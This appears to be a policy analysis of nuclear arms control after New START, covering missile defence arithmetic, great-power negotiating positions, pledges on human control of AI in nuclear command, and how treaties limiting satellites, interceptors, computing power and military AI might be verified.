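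China's position may have softened a little. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he cut 2,000 American weapons, which he called "a hard thing". If he meant the usable stockpile, the United States would keep about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's 620, and the demand would be much smaller than the one from 2020. Xi's statement also left out the usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The evidence is thin because Trump was paraphrasing and Xi promised nothing.

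China has also broken off talks over issues other than nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials met on arms control in November 2023, but Beijing then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. This is better evidence for the rivalry argument than any statement about limits on arsenals, because the talks had barely begun and nobody had asked China to accept a limit.

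### What Golden Dome does to a warhead ceiling

Golden Dome is Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States, including interceptors in orbit. Earlier administrations said their defences were meant to stop small attacks from countries such as North Korea, but Golden Dome is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles.

Missile defence matters most to a country that has already lost much of its force. Suppose a government wants 100 warheads to reach their targets after an enemy strikes first. If the enemy destroys a share *p* of the government's warheads before launch and then intercepts *D* of the rest, the government needs to start with (100 + *D*) ÷ (1 − *p*) warheads. For simplicity, *D* is a fixed number in the table.

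| Share destroyed before launch | No missile defence | Defence stops 50 | Defence stops 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 80% | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |

Without a first strike, a country can make up for each warhead the enemy's missile defence stops by adding one more. If the enemy can first destroy 80 per cent of the country's force, it must add five for each one stopped, and at 90 per cent it must add ten. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads looks generous in the middle row of the table but is too low in the bottom right corner.

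China and Russia make the same argument, without calculations, in the *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). They accuse the United States of preparing to strike first, partly with precise conventional weapons, and then use its defences against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also object that, with Golden Dome, the United States rejects the link between offensive and defensive arms, which New START's preamble acknowledged. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, highlights their conclusion that these policies create "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control. Putin and Xi criticised Golden Dome again in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over ‘Golden Dome’ plans* (2026).

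The American missile shield can make a cap unattractive even if it works poorly. New START lasted 15 years, and a government signing a treaty of similar length now would have to guess what American interceptors could do in 2041. If it guessed too low, the treaty would forbid it to expand its arsenal to compensate.

Even so, missile defence has not always prevented agreements. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, and Russia still signed New START eight years later. Putin made his one-year offer four months after denouncing Golden Dome. Russia can apparently tolerate American plans for a while, especially under a short agreement that it can leave before the interceptors are in orbit. Perkovich suggests that Washington offer China talks on trading limits on interceptors for limits on missiles with ranges above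 500 kilometres, and later make Russia a similar offer.

### Are agreements with Russia worth having?

Some American sceptics think the deadlock comes from conflicting aims more than from the terms of a treaty. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that the United States wants to preserve the present international order while Russia and China want to replace it. He concludes that Russia and China have no interest in the kind of stability that arms control is supposed to protect. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is least needed. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree to limit their weapons, but neither has a reason to seek such an agreement.

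Trachtenberg treats Russian violations as evidence of these incompatible aims. He says the Soviet Union cheated because it expected Americans to keep their promises. He also says Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, because Russia had violated both. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) made a similar case against New START three weeks before it expired. Trachtenberg would keep talking to Moscow and Beijing but would not negotiate with them.

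He also disputes the argument about missile defence. American officials hoped the ABM Treaty would remove Moscow's reason to build more missiles, but he says the greatest Soviet buildup of large missiles suited to counterforce attacks came after the treaty. Limiting Golden Dome might likewise bring no restraint in return.

Perkovich accepts that Russia has cheated but thinks the record is more mixed. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, then corrected the violation. The United States left that treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying. Perkovich also thinks a country may cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since signing, in which case the parties could adjust the terms. He disputes Gray's paradox because he thinks negotiating restraint can itself improve relations. American and Soviet stockpiles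 once reached about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads. Most of those warheads are gone, although the end of the Cold War deserves at least as much credit as the treaties.

Violations have often gone unpunished, which is the sceptics' strongest point, but a treaty that Russia breaks slightly may still be better than none. A full Russian upload, the 60 per cent increase that Kristensen and colleagues consider possible, would add about 1,080 warheads. If a treaty prevented that and Russia cheated by 50, the United States would still face about 1,000 fewer warheads than without it. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended New START, the State Department still believed that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits. That is hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg's claim that arms control *must* fail, though the claim fits the failure to negotiate anything new.

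### Do the official explanations mention AI?

The rivalry argument predicts that governments will explain their decisions without reference to AI. For the most part, they do.

| Decision | Reasons officials gave | AI, sensing or conventional attack on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | Western aims in Ukraine, British and French arsenals | Drone attacks on bomber bases |
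| The United States lets it expire, 2026 | China's buildup, Russian violations, weapons the treaty left out | None |
| China declines to join talks | Its smaller arsenal, and the duty of the largest powers to cut first | Conventional first strikes, in the 2025 statement with Russia |

When Putin announced the suspension of New START, he complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian strategic bomber bases with drones that NATO specialists had helped to equip, and that the West now wanted to inspect such sites. He was objecting to conventional strikes on nuclear forces and to inspections that could help an attacker, and he did not mention AI. He made this complaint more than two years before Ukraine's much larger raid on the bombers.

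On the American side, neither DiNanno's speech nor Rubio's essay mentions AI, the tracking of mobile missiles or conventional attacks on nuclear forces. American officials would probably leave these out even if they mattered, because the United States leads in most of them and would gain little by saying so.

The joint Chinese and Russian statement comes closest to the exposure argument. The two governments object to "deep precision strikes", to "kill chains" and to destroying missiles "left of launch", meaning before they are fired. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, so the complaint covers sensing as well as weapons. But the statement mentions AI only once, near the end, as a subject on which the two countries want to cooperate. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) reports that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 likewise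 treats AI as a subject for international rules.

### AI as an unstated reason

A government might worry about AI without saying so. China would be unlikely to announce that American software could find its mobile launchers, since that would invite an attack and weaken its claim to a reliable deterrent. Silence about AI is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders aren't worried about it, but it is still some evidence, because China and Russia have complained loudly about other threats to their forces.

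If AI does contribute to the deadlock, it probably does so by adding to the two fears governments already express. It could help conventional missiles find their targets, and it could make interceptors cheaper or more accurate. Even a modest improvement would change how many warheads a government thinks it needs. Against a defence that stops 150 warheads, an increase in the share of the arsenal destroyed before launch from 80 to 85 per cent raises the number needed from 1,250 to about 1,670. Officials asking for the extra warheads would probably blame Golden Dome, even though better targeting had caused the increase.

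Wu's account is consistent with this. He reports that China's nuclear establishment still worries about the *future* survival of its arsenal because of American counterforce and missile defence programmes. China's choice of launchers may be further evidence. The DF-31 missiles in its new silos belong to a family originally designed to move by road. Putting them in fixed silos that satellites can photograph might mean that China has lost confidence in its ability to hide them, but it might equally mean that China wants to launch on warning, or to make an attacker use hundreds of warheads on silos that may be empty.

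The timing suggests that AI has not played a large role in the deadlock. China refused to join arms control talks in 2020 for nearly the same reasons it gave in early 2026, although AI had advanced enormously in between. Commercial satellites had photographed the new silo fields by 2021, so Beijing must have planned them earlier. Russian anxiety about missile defence is decades old. AI may have strengthened these fears, but it did not start them, and the war in Ukraine, the dispute over Taiwan and the problem of three-way parity would remain without them. The present deadlock can be explained without AI, but AI could become a separate obstacle if relations improved enough for the three governments to discuss their mobile missiles.

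### Woolf's four options

Amy Woolf, who spent many years advising the US Congress on nuclear weapons, compared the choices two weeks after New START expired. Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, considers these:

1. **Negotiate with Russia alone.** A full treaty could restore limits and data exchanges. Simply keeping to the old numbers would be quicker, but Putin offered no monitoring, and the limits might slow an American response to China.
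2. **Bring China in.** Woolf thinks formal talks are unlikely because Beijing rejects both limits and transparency. Discussions about avoiding escalation might lead to more, though China's priorities would differ from Washington's.
3. **Pause arms control and modernise first.** Supporters say the United States should not hold back while its rivals expand. Critics expect a buildup to provoke more competition instead of giving Washington leverage.
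4. **Talk to both without seeking a treaty.** The three presidents would agree on broad principles while expert groups worked on hotlines, notice of missile launches and rules for preventing accidents.

Woolf prefers the fourth option because it suits Trump's taste for summits and does not interfere with American modernisation. It also avoids the parity problem, since nobody has to agree on a number. She accepts the drawback that it would do little in the near term about the growth of Russian and Chinese forces. It also would not stop the United States or Russia from loading their stored warheads.

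The case for a US-Russian limit without China is stronger if the deal is short. China has so few warheads deployed that Washington would give up little by accepting a limit for two or three years, and the deal could include a right to withdraw if China's deployed force passed an agreed size. Washington would still need some way to check Russia's numbers, and would have to drop its demand that China take part from the start.

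The Shenzhen declaration resembles the first half of Woolf's preferred plan, but it set no date for the expert work that would give it substance. AI may be one of the easier subjects for such a group, because Russia, China and the United States could agree to restrict its use in their nuclear arsenals without settling how many warheads each may have. A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment of this kind.

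## What governments have pledged about human control of nuclear weapons

If the United States, Russia and China agree to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, they will have a precedent. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" as armed forces developed AI. Britain and France have their own, longer wording, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for something broader than either. All three texts call for human control, but over different things.

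### A decision, an action or a whole system

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as resolution 80/23, quotes both earlier formulas in its preamble.

The American and Chinese pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the false alarm described earlier, software could carry out every step before the president's decision without breaking the pledge.

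Britain and France say they have a long-standing policy of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers the warning and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the orders that follow. The word "critical" weakens the pledge because each government decides for itself which actions qualify. A defence ministry might classify the program that ranks the prime minister's options as critical and the one that cleans up radar data as routine, although an error in either could lead to the same mistake.

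Resolution 80/23 demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. If a system like Russia's Perimeter relies on fixed rules, a promise about AI might not cover it, but the General Assembly's demand would. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies declaring that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to tell other governments how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold almost anything.

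| Task given to software | US and China, 2024 | Britain and France | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a missile warning is real | Allowed | Needs human involvement if critical | Needs human control and oversight |
| Ranking a leader's options | Allowed | Needs human involvement if critical | Needs human control and oversight |
| Deciding to fire | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
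| Passing on the launch order | Allowed | Needs human involvement if critical | Needs human control and oversight |
| Choosing targets for a conventional air strike | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first entry in the last column assumes that warning sensors count as part of the command system. RSIS, an international affairs school in Singapore, reads the term that way, but the resolution's operative paragraphs don't mention early warning.

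None of the quoted wording defines human control. One air force might require an officer to approve each step before it takes effect, while another might let the software proceed unless an officer objects within 30 seconds. Both could claim human control, but an officer who trusts the software too much is more likely to let an error through in the second case.

The texts also don't specify when the human has to decide. Suppose a president switches on a system that will fire if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital and loses contact with the leadership. The president could argue that a human had made the decision, only conditionally and in advance. The American and Chinese wording doesn't clearly exclude this argument. The resolution's ban on systems that "autonomously initiate" decisions comes closer to excluding it, but the president could still claim to have initiated the launch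 by switching the system on.

### Why no nuclear-armed country voted for the resolution

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is a political demand and isn't legally binding.

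According to RSIS, the American, British and French delegations objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. That is a fair description of the text. The preamble warns of distorted information, shortened response times and hallucinations, meaning false outputs that software presents as fact. It mentions potential benefits for disarmament, including better verification, but not the possibility that software could catch a false alarm before it reached the president. China gave a similar reason for abstaining.

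Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed it among themselves. If that was Russia's real objection, talks with the United States and China would help address it.

Pakistan objected that the resolution covered too little. It said the text missed risks that arise outside nuclear command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. RSIS does not list the missing risks, but one could be AI that helps conventional forces find and destroy nuclear weapons. If so, Pakistan was making part of the exposure argument.

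The Western governments probably had further reasons. A sentence about better warning would have been easy to add, and a government with no other objection could have abstained, as China did. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, similarly concludes that they wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later.

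The British and French votes support this suspicion. Both governments already say that humans must be involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. But they can interpret their own policy as they like, whereas voting for the resolution would have given other countries a text to hold them to.

The United States seems to have objected to international rules on AI more broadly. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed that one too, but Britain and France did not. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning that it might lead to a "global governance regime" for AI. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under President Biden.

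Resolution 80/23 put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. RSIS considers this continuing discussion the resolution's main achievement because governments reveal so little about their nuclear command systems.

On 4 December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration explicitly mentions early warning, whereas the resolution's demand leaves open whether it is covered. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, so none of them was there to accept or dispute the wording.

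### Trump and Xi in September 2026

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI directly with China. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the results. The two countries would use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. Separately, their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The list does not define an AI incident, and its entry on AI mentions neither nuclear weapons nor human control.

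The two governments used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the meetings the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference may only reflect Trump's taste in names, but negotiators would need a shared definition to write a rule about what the technology may do.

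An incident channel could help in a crisis. Suppose software on an American drone misreads a map and sends the drone towards a Chinese radar station. If Washington can explain the error within minutes, Beijing may be less likely to treat the flight as the start of an attack. But a government that had sent the drone deliberately would give the same explanation, and Beijing couldn't quickly tell the difference. The channel would work best if the two countries had already used it for minor incidents and found each other's reports reliable.

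The agreements may matter more for setting up regular talks than for their content. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) calls China's one-page statement light on details, but quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level and military talks as an attempt to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". Regular talks that continued through the next dispute over Taiwan would be an improvement on the arms control talks of 2023.

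### What Bessent said they agreed in Shenzhen

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi apparently went further. The fullest account comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC about it the next day. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

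- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version would apply to every strike in which software chose the target. Under the third version, a general could approve a whole air campaign in the morning and let software choose targets for the rest of the day.

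The difference affects nuclear risk because conventional strikes can hit things that nuclear forces depend on. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 officers have to approve them. In a ten-hour shift, each officer would have 12 minutes for each of 50 targets. That is long enough to look at a photograph, but perhaps not to find out whether a radar station also warns the enemy of nuclear attack. If the officers only have to approve the campaign, it's possible that nobody would check what the radar station does.

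A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so Bessent's account implies that Trump accepts at least what Biden accepted in 2024. The principle Bessent describes also covers conventional war, which the 2024 sentence does not mention. But requiring that a human be "involved" in a decision is weaker than requiring human control over it, since an officer who only receives a copy of the order is involved in some sense.

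China's published account of the meeting is more limited. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's proposal, without saying that Trump accepted it, and does not mention military uses. Xinhua published it the day before Bessent spoke, so these omissions do not amount to a denial.

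Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they remained far apart on wider rules that day. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

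Trump and Xi probably agreed that humans should stay in charge, since neither had a reason to say otherwise. But their understanding is known mainly from a television interview. Like the supposed handshake over New START in February, it lacks wording that other governments can quote, which the 2024 affirmation has. If an American and a Chinese commander disagreed about whether an automated drone attack had broken the Shenzhen understanding, they would have no agreed text to consult.

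### Where the armed forces want to use AI

A promise to keep humans in control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons would restrain governments more if they were planning to automate that decision, but most of their published interest is in other uses of AI. ORF reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian writing on the subject. Saltini is at the European Leadership Network, a research group that works on nuclear risk.

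In the American sources, the aim of using AI in early warning is to assess attacks better. In the Chinese sources it is to improve strategic warning, and in the Russian sources it is to detect threats faster and predict damage. Sources from all three countries also discuss using AI to support commanders' decisions, and some Russian sources describe it as useful for planning retaliation. For targeting, the expected benefit in the American and Chinese sources is greater accuracy, while the aim in the Russian sources is radar that recognises targets better.

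The 2024 affirmation permits all of these uses as long as a person decides whether to fire. It did not require General Cotton to change the plans he described to the Senate four months later.

A promise that covered early warning would be harder to write, because a strict version might rule out useful software. Suppose a program examines 1,000 unusual heat readings a day and discards 999 as forest fires, gas flares or sensor faults. The program would save little work if a human had to review every discarded reading, but if nobody reviewed them, the software would in effect be deciding that no attack was under way. A government could instead have people check a random sample each day, along with any reading that a second sensor supported. It is unclear whether that would count as human control under the present wording.

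Critics such as Kimball therefore want more than for a human to make the final choice. ORF notes that Chinese strategic experts have also worried about relying too much on AI systems.

### Is a narrow promise worth having?

Arguably, no government wanted to give a machine authority over nuclear weapons, so the 2024 affirmation changed no one's plans. Presidents guard that authority closely, and one who gave it to a machine would risk a catastrophic error and the loss of their most important power. The promise could even do harm by giving ministers an easy answer. A minister asked about the software that interprets missile warnings could say that humans will always control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

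The voting record partly supports this view. The United States accepted a sentence that required no change in its plans, then voted against a resolution that covered whole command systems and called for published policies. China also accepted the sentence but abstained on the resolution.

North Korea has announced a policy of automatic retaliation, and some American analysts have recommended an AI-enabled version for the United States. If warning times shrink so far that a president could not respond before a missile landed, planners in other countries might also propose a system that fires without waiting. Governments can most easily promise to reject such a system before their planners depend on it.

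Officials can also cite a public promise in debates within their own government. An American official who opposed an automatic retaliation system could point out that adopting one would break a commitment to China and might prompt Beijing to build its own. This wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would make the system politically harder to adopt.

The promise can be worthwhile and still leave most of the danger in place, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a government will automate its launch decision over the next 20 years, and that automation would carry a 5 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war. The combined risk is 0.1 per cent. If the promise halves the chance of automation, it removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, which is a large benefit for one sentence. If software that misleads a human decision-maker also adds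 a 1 per cent risk over the same period, the promise does not reduce that risk, which is 20 times as large as the one it removes.

The promise would matter more if it led to others. The best evidence that it can is that American and Chinese leaders took up human control of military AI again in 2026, after a change of president in Washington, and apparently extended the idea to conventional operations. The evidence that it helps limit arsenals is much weaker. China made the 2024 affirmation after breaking off arms control talks, which suggests that it can treat AI and warhead numbers as separate subjects. By 2026 it had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, but still not to negotiations on limiting its nuclear forces.

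## Could a treaty limit AI in nuclear targeting and command?

Russia has resisted promising human control of nuclear launches, arguing that nobody could verify how a country uses AI in its command systems. In *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, Rodgers and Horschig (2026) report that objection but still think a ban on AI-controlled launch "should be an easy win for arms control". Both could be right, because a government may keep a promise nobody can verify if it would gain little by breaking it.

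Other proposals go well beyond the launch decision, and the most ambitious would cap satellites, missile interceptors or computing power. The proposals differ in how much another government could observe and in what a country would gain by cheating.

### Banning automated launch

Rodgers and Horschig want an international ban on leaving launch decisions to AI alone. They argue that the ban would only formalize what several nuclear-armed countries already say they do. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

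The Rome appeal, issued by Nobel laureates and experts in July 2026, asked for more. Over 200 people took part in their meeting, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke. The declaration of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also proposes a treaty against "reckless integration" that would cover "nuclear command, control, and launch systems", so a program that ranked a president's options could be illegal even if the president made every decision.

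The declaration doesn't define "reckless", and governments don't agree on what a command system includes. According to the Arms Control Association, American doctrine defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations and treats NC3 as a separate term. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that in China NC3 refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore sign the same text and disagree about whether it covered an early-warning satellite. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) suggests drawing red lines around particular types and degrees of AI integration,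 which would avoid some of this disagreement over definitions.

Outsiders could observe very little of a country's compliance with a launch ban. The participants in Rome proposed no method of checking their nuclear treaty, although they asked for verification of a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. A government could show inspectors a launch switch that only a person can turn. But the inspectors would learn how the launch system works, and they couldn't rule out a second circuit that bypassed the switch.

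Even so, a cheater would gain little. Suppose Russia secretly built a system that would retaliate automatically if its leaders died. The system could not deter an American attack unless Washington knew about it, and telling Washington would reveal the violation. Meanwhile, Russia would risk an accidental launch. The ban is therefore more likely to fail through open withdrawal in a crisis than through secret cheating. A broader ban on AI in warning and advice would be more tempting to break, because faster warning is useful even if kept secret.

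### Automated stops against escalation

Kimball leaves the design of his automated "firebreaks" against nuclear escalation to technical talks among the nuclear-armed states. One possible version would stop targeting software from proposing a strike on any site that serves an enemy's nuclear forces unless two senior officers approved it.

In the earlier example, an air force making 1,000 strikes a day unknowingly hit such a site twice a day. A firebreak that caught nine out of ten of these strikes would reduce that to one every five days, but it could protect only the sites on its list. If Russia supplied the list, it would give Washington the locations of its most important command posts and radars. Russia might also list ordinary air-defence radars to protect them from attack. If Washington compiled the list from its own intelligence, Russia would reveal nothing, but the list would miss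 some of the sites that matter most.

Experts from both countries have proposed a similar rule for cyberattacks. Brookings, an American think tank, published the proposals together in *Advancing human control of military AI*, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would prohibit AI from attacking those systems autonomously, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments can't use the same words for different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

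A country under cyberattack might detect the intrusion but not know whether a person had ordered it. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

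A government that secretly disabled its firebreak could attack faster and choose from more targets. But it would also lose protection against starting a nuclear war by mistake, so it has a reason of its own to leave the firebreak on. That reason would weaken in a long war if the other side's radars were helping to shoot down its aircraft.

### Reports and audits

Kimball proposes regular reports and independent audits that would require each government to disclose which AI tools it uses in nuclear operations and what it is doing to reduce the risks. These measures would not forbid any use of AI.

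Outsiders could check some countries' reports much better than others. An American report that left out AI in early warning would contradict what commanders have told the Senate. Russian and Chinese officials say far less in public, so their omissions would be harder to spot. A government that left out its most dangerous program would avoid criticism and still learn about its rival's programs. An honest report also carries a risk, because if Washington disclosed that its warning software relied heavily on one kind of satellite, Russia would know which satellites to blind.

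Daley proposes a principle for limits on training AI models, "filterability", that would also help here. Auditors should be able to separate their finding on compliance from everything else they might learn, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what they collected and kept. For example, auditors could test each country's warning software on 100 simulated false alarms, drawn at random from a large set, and publish only the number it mistook for attacks. Neither country would have to describe its satellites, but the auditors would still have to trust that the software they tested was the software on duty.

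Governments could develop such tests before they agree on any limits. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Perry World House notes that the companies developing AI have already published some of their testing practices, which makes those practices easier to cite in an agreement than those of a classified program.

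The declaration from Rome includes a more modest proposal that each nuclear-armed state conduct "fail-safe reviews" of how vulnerable its forces are to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. A country would benefit from a review even if no other country did one, so its rivals would hardly need to verify it, though they also would not learn the results.

### Limits on the search for hidden weapons

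In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller suggests using verifiable limits on technologies and weapons to support a promise not to target retaliatory forces. She admits that the history of controlling technology "is not encouraging".

The promise on its own would be almost impossible to check. Missile targets are stored in computers, and a country can change them without moving anything a satellite could see. A country that cheated might also gain more than it would under any other proposal, because a secret plan to destroy the other side's submarines and mobile launchers would be the first step towards disarming that side.

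A limit on physical searching would be easier to verify. Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep underwater drones at least 100 km from each other's missile submarine bases. China could patrol the zone and display any drone it caught. A few drones might still follow a submarine out to sea undetected, but tracking the whole submarine force continuously would take dozens. If the United States used 60 drones and China had a 5 per cent chance of catching each one, China would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. No comparable zone could keep satellites from passing over Chinese or Russian territory.

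### Caps on satellites, interceptors and computing power

Pimpale mentions caps on satellites, interceptors and computing power for military research. Each cap would slow a country trying to turn a lead in AI into the ability to disarm its rivals.

A cap on satellites would limit how often a country could look at the same place, and other governments could count the satellites from the ground. A cap on interceptors would apply most naturally to those in orbit. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) went further and proposed a three-country treaty banning missile defences in space. The proposal's heading, "Approaching the Third Rail?", refers to how dangerous the subject is for American politicians.

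Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, model how many space-based interceptors a country would need against different opponents. These satellites are designed to ram a missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. Because they orbit the Earth, most are out of range at any moment. If one in 50 is close enough to reach a missile in time, a cheater that hid 100 extra interceptors among its other satellites could stop two more missiles. To stop 50 more, it would need 2,500 extra interceptors, which other countries would notice. An interceptor cap can therefore tolerate some cheating.

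Computing power is harder to cap. A government can find most large data centres because of their size, their heavy electricity use and the small number of companies that supply their chips. But Pimpale's cap would apply only to military research, and the same data centre might run a shopping assistant and design missiles at different times of day. A cap on all computing power would be easier to measure, but governments are unlikely to accept one because it would affect their whole economies.

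Daley considers a milder rule, under which the United States and China would each declare any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it. This would give each country warning of what the other was developing without stopping either. He says any threshold for declaring runs would lose its meaning, because engineers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and a model can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers, with no further training. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run just below the threshold would accomplish nine times as much after two years. A cheater could also split a run among several companies or countries.

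### Why hardware is easier to check than software

Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who explain these differences by two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, that access reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty.

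Missile silos are favourable on both counts, because they have no other use. AI is more like Daley's contrasting example, a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of trade secrets.

| What a treaty would limit | Do military and civilian versions look different? | How widely do countries use it? | Can an outsider count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
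| Missile silos | Yes | For one purpose | Yes |
| Radar satellites | Often not | Widely | Yes |
| Interceptors in orbit | Perhaps only after a test | For one purpose | Roughly |
| Advanced AI chips | No | Very widely | Roughly, in large data centres |
| Models that rank targets | No | Widely | No |

The table shows that hardware is not always easy to distinguish. Between 1978 and 1989, American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to destroy it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused.

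A hardware cap can avoid this problem by counting every object of a given kind, whatever its purpose. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each agreed to operate no more than 30 radar satellites, including commercial ones. Launches are hard to hide, and ground radars and telescopes can follow the satellites in orbit. Radar satellites also have to transmit pulses, which receivers can detect. If one country had 34, the other two could detect the extra four without inspecting any satellites or determining whether they were used for farming or targeting.

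A country could get round the cap mainly by keeping spare satellites in a warehouse and launching them in a crisis. Tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 satellites, by the estimate discussed earlier, so a country with 30 in orbit would need at least 20 more. Its rivals would see the launches before the new satellites were ready to use, and would have time to disperse their mobile launchers or protest.

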